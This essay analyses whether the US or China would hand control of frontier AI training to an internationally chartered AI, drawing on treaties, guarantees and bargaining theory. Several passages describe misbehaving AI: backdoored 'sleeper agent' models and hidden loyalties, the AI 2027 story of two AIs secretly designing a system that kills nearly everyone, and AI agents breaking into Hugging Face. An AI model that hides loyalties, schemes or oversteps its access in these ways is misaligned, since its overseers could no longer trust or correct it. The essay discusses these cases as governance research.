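The United States can stay out because it has another way to mine the international seabed. A 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to do so (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For decades the law hardly mattered because mining was not profitable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations*, a law firm's briefing from early 2026, NOAA had issued exploration permits but never one for commercial extraction.

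That may soon change. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed mining, and in January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and extraction together. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* reports that one company applied for both on 6 February. Shaping Tomorrow's *Mining the Commons Alone* (2026) says the application covers about 65,000 square kilometres and that the company expects a permit by the end of March 2027. The Seabed Authority ended its March 2026 session without finishing its own mining rules.

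Staying out of the Law of the Sea Convention has some disadvantages for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* quotes a 2017 notice in which NOAA warned that a company's rights under American law "are not secured internationally". But this has not been enough to make the United States join. Other states made concessions in 1994 without getting American ratification in return, and the weaker rules have bound them ever since. States negotiating a chartered AI could avoid this by agreeing that any concession to a leader lapses unless the leader joins.

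### Two designs for advanced AI

Two detailed proposals for AI divide control in very different ways. Neither creates a chartered AI, because humans would still make the decisions.

William MacAskill modelled Forethought's joint project on the satellite organisation and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for most decisions, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what principles it follows, when to deploy it, when to release its weights and how to amend the treaty.

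The founders' agreement could matter much more than the two-thirds vote. MacAskill suggests nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If only they had bought shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 percent sold so far. That is about 78 percent of the votes cast, so it could reach two-thirds alone. But it would still need five other founders to agree, so the others could stop the project from deploying a model that the United States wanted. They could not make the project do anything the United States opposed, because they could not reach two-thirds without it.

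MacAskill backs up these votes with physical controls, in case the United States tried to seize the project after it built AGI. Half the data centres would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, New Zealand could shut down a data centre in Texas, which an American president might find harder to accept than losing a vote.

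MacAskill's main argument for joining is that the plan would entrench American dominance by putting Washington in charge of most decisions at a monopoly. How much Washington would value its partners' money or fear their threats depends on what its leaders expect from AI:

- If they expect something as important as electricity, sharing the cost is a considerable attraction.
- If they expect AI to improve itself explosively, money matters less, but threats from countries that fear losing everything become more believable.

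MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect explosive progress, but that they probably won't expect it. His case depends on the United States keeping most of the control, so it would be a poor argument for putting American training runs under an authority that Washington could not direct.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives equal vetoes to the council's first two members, the United States and China. The council could amend the treaty for every country in it, while countries outside the council, such as India, could only recommend amendments.

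The two leaders would also keep much control over enforcement. The council could order a surprise inspection only if both agreed, so either could shield its own laboratories from one. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. This is the closest the draft comes to letting anyone else bind the two leaders. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, or attack it as a last resort, without asking permission. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker could block a condemnation if that required consensus.

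Even so, the United States would lose more freedom under MIRI's draft than under MacAskill's. A Security Council veto usually leaves a state free to keep doing what it was already doing, but MIRI's treaty bans large training runs from the start, so vetoing a change to the limits keeps the ban in place. If the United States wanted to raise the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, China could block the change. MacAskill's limit for training without the project's approval is a thousand times higher.

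A leader that signed MIRI's treaty would therefore sacrifice a lot, but it would know nearly all the terms in advance. A chartered AI would make new decisions that the leader could not foresee, and a government might accept a very strict rule more readily than an authority with discretion.

### One AI with two owners

A chartered AI would often have to choose between its members' interests. Suppose it can approve a training run that would help the United States or one that would help China, but not both. The obvious approach is to give each country's interests a fixed weight. The economist John Harsanyi showed that this is efficient when the two sides share the same beliefs, meaning that no other policy would be better for one side without being worse for the other.

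Fixed weights are not efficient when the sides disagree about the facts. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for an AI that serves two owners, such as two nations sharing an extremely powerful system. To be efficient, the AI has to judge each action's value to an owner by that owner's beliefs, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the AI has since observed. If Washington thought an event twice as likely as Beijing did, and the event happens, Washington's weight doubles relative to Beijing's. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple AI of this kind and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

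Suppose the two countries start with equal weights but disagree about safety. Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI accident in any year, while Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance. A year without an accident changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.4, or two to one in Washington's favour. An accident changes them to 0.2 and 0.6, or three to one in Beijing's favour. If each country values control at the square root of its share, as in some of the earlier examples, the efficient division of control squares the ratio of the weights, so a two-to-one ratio gives Washington four times as much control as Beijing.

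| What happens | Weights, US to China | US share of control | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident in the first year | 2 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Accident in the first year | 1 to 3 | 10% | 90% |
| No accident in two years | 4 to 1 | 94% | 6% |

Before the outcome is known, Washington values the first year of this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 61 percent of the control, and Beijing values it as much as a guaranteed 56 percent. Both prefer it to a fixed half because each expects the other to lose.

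When the bets are settled, one of them loses and may then prefer to race. The first minimum-share example valued control in the same way, and there the leader needed 26 percent and the follower 11 percent. If their chances in a race haven't changed, Washington would rather race than keep its 10 percent after an accident, and Beijing would rather race than keep its 6 percent after two quiet years. Critch and Russell recognise that such contracts help only if the owners still honour them once they know who has won the bets.

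The prospect of a walkout could also prevent the deal. If Beijing expects Washington to leave after an accident, Beijing can lose the bet but never benefit from winning it, so it would do better to ask for a fixed half.

The countries might stick to a smaller bet. Suppose they bet only once, and the one whose prediction proves better gets 70 percent of the control while the other gets 30 percent. Washington would value this as highly as a guaranteed 61 percent and Beijing as highly as a guaranteed 52 percent, so both would still prefer it to a fixed 50 percent. Neither could end up below its minimum share. The bet has to be limited because, as Critch points out, the theorem doesn't account for outside options.

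The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. An AI that served only the United States would be efficient, because any change that helped China would make the United States worse off. The two governments would therefore have to bargain over the starting weights, just as they would over fixed shares.

Even a small bet has a further problem if the AI also decides who won. Deciding whether an accident was serious takes some judgment, and a country that lost control because of the AI's judgment would surely dispute it. The country would then look for a way to overrule the AI or leave the arrangement.

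### Who can overrule the AI, and who can leave?

Rost's definition of a chartered AI requires that humans be able to override it, and the AI's authority depends on how many votes an override takes. Suppose the United States has 52 percent of the votes, as in MacAskill's plan. If a simple majority can cancel a ruling, Washington can cancel any ruling by itself, and the AI is only an adviser. If it takes two-thirds, Washington needs other countries' votes to cancel a ruling, but they still can't cancel one without Washington's.

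China would want the same protection, which would take more than a third of the votes. If the United States also had slightly more than a third, all other countries together would have less than a third, and a ruling would stand unless both powers wanted to cancel it. This is roughly the Security Council veto in reverse. Each power could stop others from cancelling a decision but could not cancel one alone, so neither would have the protection it insisted on in 1945.

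If the AI has a physical off switch, the charter needs to say what members may train while it is off. If they may train whatever they like, anyone with a switch can escape a ruling by using it. Under a ban on all frontier training until the AI is back on, a country that used its switch would stop its own training as well as everyone else's. The charter could then give Washington and Beijing a switch each without giving either a lawful way to race, which might go some way towards meeting their public demands for human control. The leader would still have a reason to object, since a rival that was falling behind could use its switch to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

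The right to leave would give a member a delayed veto. If the United States could withdraw on twelve months' notice and keep its data centres, it could start a forbidden training run after waiting a year. The threat to withdraw might also persuade other members to vote for an override. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would require a departing state to give up or disable its chip-making equipment during the notice period, along with every cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). If the state later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack the project. The draft also suggests that the United States and China could install switches to permanently disable each other's clusters.

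A leader could reasonably call this a right to leave in name only. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the great powers could accept that because their vetoes kept the Security Council from ever acting against them. A leader that gave up its veto under a chartered AI would need an exit much more. If the other members insisted on denying it both a veto and a usable exit, they would be asking for more than any great power conceded in 1945.

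### When is it no longer a transfer of control?

A leader might try to keep whole subjects outside the AI's authority. Rost's definition already leaves everything outside a named domain to national and local institutions, so a country could keep control of its taxes, courts and nuclear weapons without weakening the AI's authority over training runs. An exception for national security would weaken that authority far more, because a government could claim that the exception covers almost any frontier training run.

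The United States has used an exception of this kind before. In 1946 it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in disputes with other states that did the same, but excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Senator Tom Connally proposed those words, which allowed Washington to decide for itself which cases the court could not hear.

Each power a leader reserves makes it more willing to sign but can also make the AI less able to prevent a catastrophe. In the first minimum-share example, the chartered AI's 5 percent risk of catastrophe left about 16 percent of the control to bargain over. If a national security exception raised that risk to 15 percent, the leader would need 56 percent of the control and the follower 38 percent, leaving only 6 percent. If the exception made the AI as dangerous as the race, nothing would be left to bargain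 over, and the leader would have no reason to sign.

Some of the powers a leader might keep would do much less harm than others. It matters most whether the leader could lawfully start a training run that the AI had forbidden.

| Power the leader keeps | Could it start a forbidden run? |
|---|---|
| Veto over extending the AI's authority to new subjects | No |
| Enough votes to block an override | No |
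| Off switch, with frontier training banned while the AI is off | No |
| Exit after giving up its chips | Not while a member, and it would have to rebuild after leaving |
| Exit with its data centres intact | Yes, after the notice period |
| The right to decide what counts as national security | Yes, at once |
| Veto over individual rulings | Yes, at once |

A leader that kept only the first four powers would still cede control over its training runs. If it also kept the fifth, it would cede that control only for as long as it chose to stay. If it kept either of the last two, it could reverse any transfer of control the same day.

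The United States demanded the last two when it joined the Security Council and accepted the court's jurisdiction. It was more flexible over Intelsat, though a bad decision there could harm its finances or prestige but not its security. The first four powers might satisfy a government that feared the race more than the AI's rulings. No great power has yet accepted such terms on a matter it thought essential to its survival.

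## Could a leader trust the guarantees it was given?

A leading power that closed its frontier programme would depend on what other states promised in return. They might promise not to attack it, build a rival AI in secret or vote away its income. A security guarantee is a promise to protect a state, or not to attack it, in return for that state giving up a means of defence. Ukraine accepted the best-known one in 1994.

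### What Ukraine got for its warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, the third-largest stockpile in the world, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not have fired the missiles without finding a way to control them. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) with Ukraine in Budapest.

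The three powers said they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They would not use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allowed, and would not use economic pressure to gain advantages from it. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would ask the Security Council to help. If a question arose about any of these commitments, they would "consult". None of them promised to defend Ukraine. The promises are "assurances" in the English text, but the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian texts use the word for "guarantees".

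In 2014, Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. President Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Ukraine asked for the consultations it was entitled to, and Russia stayed away. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022 and used its veto in the Security Council. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, more than the Budapest Memorandum required, but did not send their armies to fight.

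The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) describes the exchange as a decision that still haunts Kyiv. Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* concludes that governments should stop using such assurances to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan made the same bargain on the same day, and Russia has invaded neither. But the Budapest promises to Ukraine failed when Russia had a strong motive to break them, which is when a guarantee matters most.

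A leading AI power would have more to lose than Ukraine did, since it would be giving up a working programme that it fully controlled. But it would be safer afterwards than Ukraine was, because it would keep its nuclear weapons. China could not treat a United States without frontier AI the way Russia treated Ukraine, unless China then built an AI that could overcome those weapons.

Libya's experience was different, because nobody promised to protect its government. In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi, who was still far from having a nuclear bomb, agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States removed his nuclear equipment, lifted sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, Western aircraft bombed Gaddafi's troops, and rebels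 killed him. North Korea's government said that year that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack.

The evidence that Western governments tricked Gaddafi into giving up his weapons programmes is weak, since they dealt with him for years before a rebellion changed their minds. A leader thinking of ceding control might find this more worrying than a trick, because no charter could list every reason other states might one day have for turning on a former leading power.

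### How often do guarantees work?

Ukraine and Libya are well-known cases partly because they turned out badly. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) looked for a broader pattern, combining statistics with a close look at South Korea between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. They conclude that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

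The kind of guarantee may matter a great deal. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* finds strong evidence that when a protector bases nuclear weapons abroad, its ally has less motive to build its own. It finds very limited evidence that alliances have this effect and none that foreign troops do. Reiter also explains that a threatened state might turn protection down because it fears its protector will abandon it in a war, and it may also fear being dragged into one.

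Writing for LSE in 2014, Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser report that public alliance commitments from nuclear states help prevent attacks, and that stationing nuclear weapons abroad adds little. This seems to conflict with Reiter, but Fuhrmann and Sechser measured whether enemies attacked, while Reiter measured whether allies felt safe enough to go without their own nuclear weapons. A promise could deter an enemy and still leave the ally nervous. Reiter's measure is the relevant one for a leader deciding whether to sign a charter.

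Precise promises seem to reassure states more than vague ones. In *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, Narang finds that states with more precise and institutionalised alliances with a nuclear power spend less on defence and are less likely to pursue their own nuclear weapons. This may be partly because protectors make their clearest promises to the allies they value most. Still, a charter that set out exactly how members would respond to an attack on a former leader would be a better offer than a promise to consult.

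Allies also watch whether their protectors keep earlier promises. South Korea became interested in nuclear weapons after President Nixon unexpectedly withdrew an American infantry division, according to Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War*. The threat of losing protection can also keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, as it did in Gerzhoy's account of West Germany.

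In all these cases, a stronger state protected a weaker one. The United States has no stronger state to turn to, and its allies could not defend it against a China that had secretly built superintelligence. China is in the same position, with fewer allies. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a leading power could persuade Japan or Germany to stay out of the race than of who could reassure the leading power itself.

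### The promise weakens once the leader has paid

Even if every government meant its promises, ceding control would change what each could gain by breaking them. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's ten-year example, in which the player who will soon be weaker fights at once.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that peace between two states breaks down if power shifts in a single period by more than the two together save by not fighting. Better intelligence can't prevent this, because both states in the model already know each other's strength.

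The same logic applies to racing. In the first minimum-share example, racing was worth 0.48 to the leader, which had a 60 percent chance of winning, and 0.32 to the follower. A deal with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe would be worth 0.95 in total, a surplus of 0.15 over the combined value of racing.

Suppose the leader signs and closes its programme, which cuts its chance of winning a restarted race to 20 percent. The follower's chance rises to 80 percent, so it could get 0.64 by walking out and can insist on at least that much for staying. This leaves at most 0.31 for the leader, whatever the charter originally gave it. A leader that expected this would race instead, since racing is worth 0.48 to it.

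The deal could still hold after a smaller shift. If the leader's chance of winning a restarted race fell by no more than about 19 percentage points, to 41 percent, the follower could not demand so much that the leader would regret signing. Keeping some trained staff and idle chips might be enough to stay within that limit, but the follower would then suspect that the leader was planning to restart.

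Ceding control slowly might also help. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which states bargain over land that is a source of military strength, as Czechoslovakia was in 1938. If every small concession shifts power only slightly, the states never fight, because the stronger one makes a series of demands that are each just small enough for the other to accept. War becomes possible if one concession, such as a vital mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in strength. If fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, which Powell thinks is a more natural assumption, the jump has to be fairly large to make war possible.

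A weakening state can tolerate small steps because it keeps enjoying benefits between them. A leader that wound down its AI programme over two years, before most of the gains from AI had arrived, would enjoy very few benefits in the meantime, so two quick losses of 15 points would be almost as bad for it as a single loss of 30. Some steps, such as giving up its last large data centre, might also be equivalent to losing the mountain pass.

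### Could the AI keep the promise?

Losing strength hurts the leader in this example only because the follower can still race. If the chartered AI found and stopped nine out of ten secret projects, and a state it caught got nothing, cheating would be worth only about 0.06 to the follower, down from 0.64. The leader would still be weaker, but the follower would have little to threaten it with. A chartered AI could give the leader protection that no stronger state can offer.

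*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how such an enforcer might last. Human institutions drift because their founders die and their successors want different things. An AI-run institution could store an exact record of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors, as computers already do with files. It could also compare later versions of its AIs with the originals, and restore the originals if the later versions had changed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years.

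This would reassure a leader that worried about the next Chinese government, or about how other members would vote in 20 years. But it assumes the builders can give an AI the goals they intend. If they made a mistake, the same techniques would preserve it, and a leader without an army that could resist the institution could do nothing about it.

A less drastic option is for each government to keep its own AI. *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states design their AI agents to refuse actions that would violate particular treaties. To break an arms treaty today, a government needs engineers, guards and officials who will do the work and keep quiet about it. If AI agents held those jobs and refused to help break the treaty, the government would have to retrain or replace them, which might give other states time to notice.

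If governments used AI agents that refused to break treaties, treaties would be more believable without any authority above the states that signed them. But the leader would also have to verify the agents. Washington would need to know that the Chinese government's agents would refuse to break the treaty, and that Beijing had no other agents that would break it if ordered to.

Neither idea protects the leader during the handover. A chartered AI can't stop a secret project until it can recognise one and enforce its rulings, for example through control over large stocks of chips. The leader would want to keep its own programme running until then. The follower would object that the leader could cancel the handover at the last moment and keep whatever it had learned, much as Soviet officials objected to the order of steps in 1946.

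Russia was one of the states that had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and it invaded anyway. A chartered AI strong enough to protect the United States from China would also be strong enough to coerce the United States, which would then have nobody else to ask for help. The United States could insist on a weaker AI that relied on member states to carry out its rulings, but then it would again depend on those states' promises.

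### Would a permanent charter be easier to agree on?

A leader that feared broken promises might ask for a charter that nobody could undo. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, suggests that this would make the negotiation harder. States that want to cooperate have to choose one of many possible agreements and then enforce it. Earlier theorists concentrated on enforcement, where a long future helps because a state that cheats today could lose many years of cooperation. Fearon shows that a long future also gives states a reason to hold out for better terms when they bargain, since they will have to live with those terms for longer.

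Suppose better terms would be worth $10 billion a year to a state, and every year without an agreement costs it $40 billion. If the agreement will last five years, the better terms are worth $50 billion, so holding out for much more than a year makes no sense. If it will last 50 years, they are worth $500 billion, and the state could reasonably hold out for 12 years. Its rival can make the same calculation, and both might wait for years while the race continues. Fearon thinks this kind of bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms race better than theories concerned only with cheating.

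A permanent charter would be the extreme case, because it would fix American and Chinese votes, incomes and the definition of a dangerous training run for all future generations. Each country would therefore have a reason to fight over every clause. The political scientist Dustin Tingley finds a related problem when one side expects to grow stronger. The more likely the two sides are to deal with each other again, the more the declining side has to fear from those later dealings, and the more likely war becomes.

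The danger of the race should limit how long states hold out. Suppose each year of delay carries a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything, and a state is holding out for 55 percent of the benefits instead of 45. After about four years, the accumulated risk outweighs the gain, even if the charter would last forever, because a longer future increases both the value of better terms and the loss from a catastrophe. Fearon's problem is therefore worst when governments don't take the risk of catastrophe seriously, or when each believes it can wait safely because the other will give in first.

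Members could lower the stakes by renegotiating the terms every ten years, when they renewed the AI's mandate. But a leader that had closed its programme would have far less to bargain with the second time, so renegotiation would avoid the problem Fearon describes but expose the leader to the one Powell describes. Members could compromise by making some terms permanent, such as a ban on attacking a former leader, and leaving others open, such as how to divide the income. The leader would probably want more of the terms to be permanent than the follower would.

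### Whose orders would the AI follow?

A leader can rely on a chartered AI only if it has no hidden loyalty. An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve all member states while secretly favouring one of them, or a company or official that helped build it. Someone could give an AI such a loyalty by interfering with its training or altering the finished model. American and Chinese negotiators would each worry about the other country's engineers doing this.

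A leader could not confirm the guarantees just by watching how the AI behaves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, then do something harmful. Standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A chartered AI could similarly rule fairly on hundreds of minor disputes and then favour one member in the most important one.

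Inspectors have a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty if they can see how the model was made. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only interact with the model from outside, did not. This is encouraging, but the model was far less capable than a chartered AI would have to be, and a government hiding a loyalty would try much harder than researchers setting a test.

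States could reduce the danger by building the AI together. They could agree on all the training data, use computers that both sides had examined, and keep separate records to confirm that they were running the model they had approved. Every update would need the same checks. The United States and China have experts who could do this work, but most other members don't and would have to trust one of the two or hire independent experts.

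An AI might also be loyal to no government. In one ending of the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), an American AI and a Chinese AI jointly design a system called Consensus-1, supposedly to keep the peace between their countries. Both governments install it on chips that can run nothing else and would show signs of tampering. But the two AIs have secretly designed it to serve their own goals, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

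The story shows how two governments could check carefully for each other's sabotage and still miss the main danger, though it is not evidence that this would happen. The chips made it hard for either government to change Consensus-1, which was a good safeguard only if the design was sound. Both governments had relied on their AIs to judge the design because no human could. Real governments could insist on a system simple enough for people to examine, but it might be less capable than the secret projects it was supposed to stop.

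### Could a rival be building another AI in secret?

A loyal AI would not protect the leader from a more capable one that somebody else was hiding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's plan for a halt without a chartered AI, has the most detailed scheme for finding secret projects. The scheme relies on tracking chips. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones as factories made them. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the monitoring.

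The United States and China would also gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely entirely on inspectors. MIRI's researchers admit that better training methods could weaken the scheme and that the checks might leak sensitive information.

Information leaked through inspections can prevent a deal altogether. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough for one state to be confident that the other is not cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no level of inspection will work. In their model, if inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

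Iraq is their most striking example. It had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003 and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. American officials took this to mean he was hiding weapons. Both countries would have been better off with a deal that let inspectors confirm the truth.

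Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Similarly, most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

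Spies can count large data centres too, but inspectors would still have to go inside. The same buildings may hold a company's training methods, its customers' data and work for the armed forces. AI has two features that, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), make arms control harder. Its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart, so inspectors would need to see more. It is also deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, so they would see more secrets.

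Leaks would especially hurt the leader, because much of its advantage consists of methods that a rival could copy. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a secret project if nobody noticed and lose 5 if inspectors caught it. Inspections then deter cheating only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. If inspectors learn the leader's methods, and each 10 percentage points of detection lowers its chance of winning by two points, inspections this strict would lower that chance by about 13 points. That is less than the 19 points the leader could accept losing in the earlier example. If each 10 points of detection lowers its chance by three points instead, the leader loses 20, and the deal fails before it has ceded anything else.

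In another way, inspections would be easier for the United States to accept than for China. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be less risky for a country where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on the government. Chinese officials would worry more about what inspectors might learn about their political system. American companies would worry about losing trade secrets, though, and might press Washington to refuse inspections.

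Rivals have worked around such problems before. An analysis in War on the Rocks points out that states have reached arms control agreements whether relations were tense or good, and that people often misunderstand what happens after a violation. Limits on AI could start with what each side can monitor for itself, such as the number and size of large data centres. Those limits would be weaker than a ban on particular training runs, and a few well-hidden clusters might escape them.

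The leader could allow an AI inspector much more access if it reported only violations. Such an inspector might have eased the dispute of 1946. But the leader would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalty before letting it into the most secret laboratories.

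## When could a leader sign, and who at home must approve?

Even a leader that trusted every guarantee could wait too long to sign, or sign a charter that its own legislature then rejected.

### Before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power after superintelligence. In their example, the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race. Both might agree to this today, because a state would rather be sure of 20 percent of all power and resources than have a 20 percent chance of getting everything. A country that has already built superintelligence no longer has any reason to share.

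This preference depends on diminishing returns, which earlier examples represented by valuing a share at its square root. If the race and the agreement are equally dangerous, a state with a chance *p* of winning needs a share of at least *p*² to accept the agreement. The two states' minimum shares then leave 2*p*(1 − *p*) to bargain over.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share | Follower's minimum share | Left to bargain over |
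|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

The pact that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would not create a chartered AI, and the winner could break it. A chartered AI might enforce such a promise, but only if the members finished it before either had won. They may not have long, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. The treaty banning all nuclear tests took two and a half years to negotiate in the 1990s, even though diplomats had been discussing the subject for decades.

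The current race is close enough that neither side can be sure of winning, which should favour an early deal. But it may also be too close for either side to slow down safely. In the moratorium model, Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly equal, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins. The incentive to cheat on a deal would therefore be strongest when both states had the most to gain from one.

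Governments may also learn about the danger and the likely winner at the same time. If an American laboratory built a system that could do AI research without human help, officials in Washington might start to take superintelligence seriously, but they would also conclude that the United States was about to win.

### Would a winner tie its own hands?

The political scientist John Ikenberry gives a reason a winner might share power. In *After Victory* (2001), he studies how states that had just won great wars treated other states, mainly in 1815, 1919 and 1945. Such a state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit its own power. Ikenberry argues that building these institutions can serve the winner's interests, because its lead will probably fade and institutions founded at the height of its power can outlast that lead. Weaker states join because the limits protect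 them from being dominated or abandoned.

Suppose a winner could hold 90 percent of the control for ten years, then 30 percent for the next forty, an average of 42 percent. It would do better to accept a steady 60 percent for all fifty years. But if superintelligence let it keep 90 percent throughout, it would refuse the offer. Ikenberry's argument therefore works for AI only if the winner expects others to catch up.

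His best case also shows how little a winner might concede. After 1945 the United States gave its allies a real say over trade, money and defence. But it kept its Security Council veto, and it offered to give up the bomb only on terms that let it go last. It could also abandon its commitments. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a central part of the postwar monetary system, without consulting the allies who relied on it.

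Ikenberry thinks democracies make more convincing promises of restraint because other governments can watch their debates and lobby their politicians. If he is right, a victorious China would have more trouble convincing Washington of its restraint than a victorious United States would have convincing Beijing, although neither would find it easy.

### Would a disaster change their minds?

Nuclear history partly supports the many people who expect governments to share control over AI only after a catastrophe. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took only five months to agree on a convention requiring them to warn one another about nuclear accidents.

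Neither disaster led to a shared authority. The 1963 ban left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1986 convention left each government in charge of its own reactors.

The AI incidents of 2026 have had a similar result so far. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talks and an incident channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares to the nuclear hotline. But the break-in killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a far worse incident.

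A disaster could also make leaders race harder. In November, Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If a Chinese model caused a catastrophe, many American officials would probably reach the same conclusion.

Another problem for supporters of a chartered AI is that a disaster caused by a rogue AI might make people less willing to put another AI in charge. Suppose a disaster raises the perceived risk of the race from 20 to 40 percent, and that of the chartered AI from 5 to 30 percent. In the first minimum-share example, the two states' minimum shares would then add up to 86 percent of control instead of 84, making a deal slightly harder. Such a disaster might help a treaty to halt development much more.

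Waiting for a disaster is also a gamble that the first one will be small enough to survive.

### Two negotiations at once

A president who wanted a charter would have to negotiate with the other government and with people at home. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes this as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other while each also needs approval from domestic ratifiers, such as a legislature, a ruling party or interest groups strong enough to block the deal. Putnam calls the set of agreements a country's ratifiers would approve its win-set. A deal can succeed only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

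In the first minimum-share example, both governments would accept any deal that gave the United States between about 51 and 66 percent of the control. Suppose 51 senators would approve a charter that gave it at least 55 percent, but 67 would approve only at 62 percent or more. The governments would have 11 points to bargain over if a simple majority were enough, but only four under a two-thirds rule. If the 67th senator insisted on 70 percent, no charter could pass under that rule, even though both governments wanted one.

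Putnam also observes that a small win-set can help a negotiator. If an American president truthfully told Xi that the Senate would reject anything under 62 percent, Xi might concede more than he had intended. But a president who overstated the Senate's demands could lose the deal. Xi would find it harder to cite limits on his own authority, since few people abroad think China's legislature can overrule him.

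Foreign governments can also negotiate with both a leader and the officials under him. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that Beijing now needs to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team, because divisions within his administration are driving the latest chip restrictions. An American president who agreed on a charter with Xi might still have to win over his own Commerce Department.

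### Sixty-seven senators

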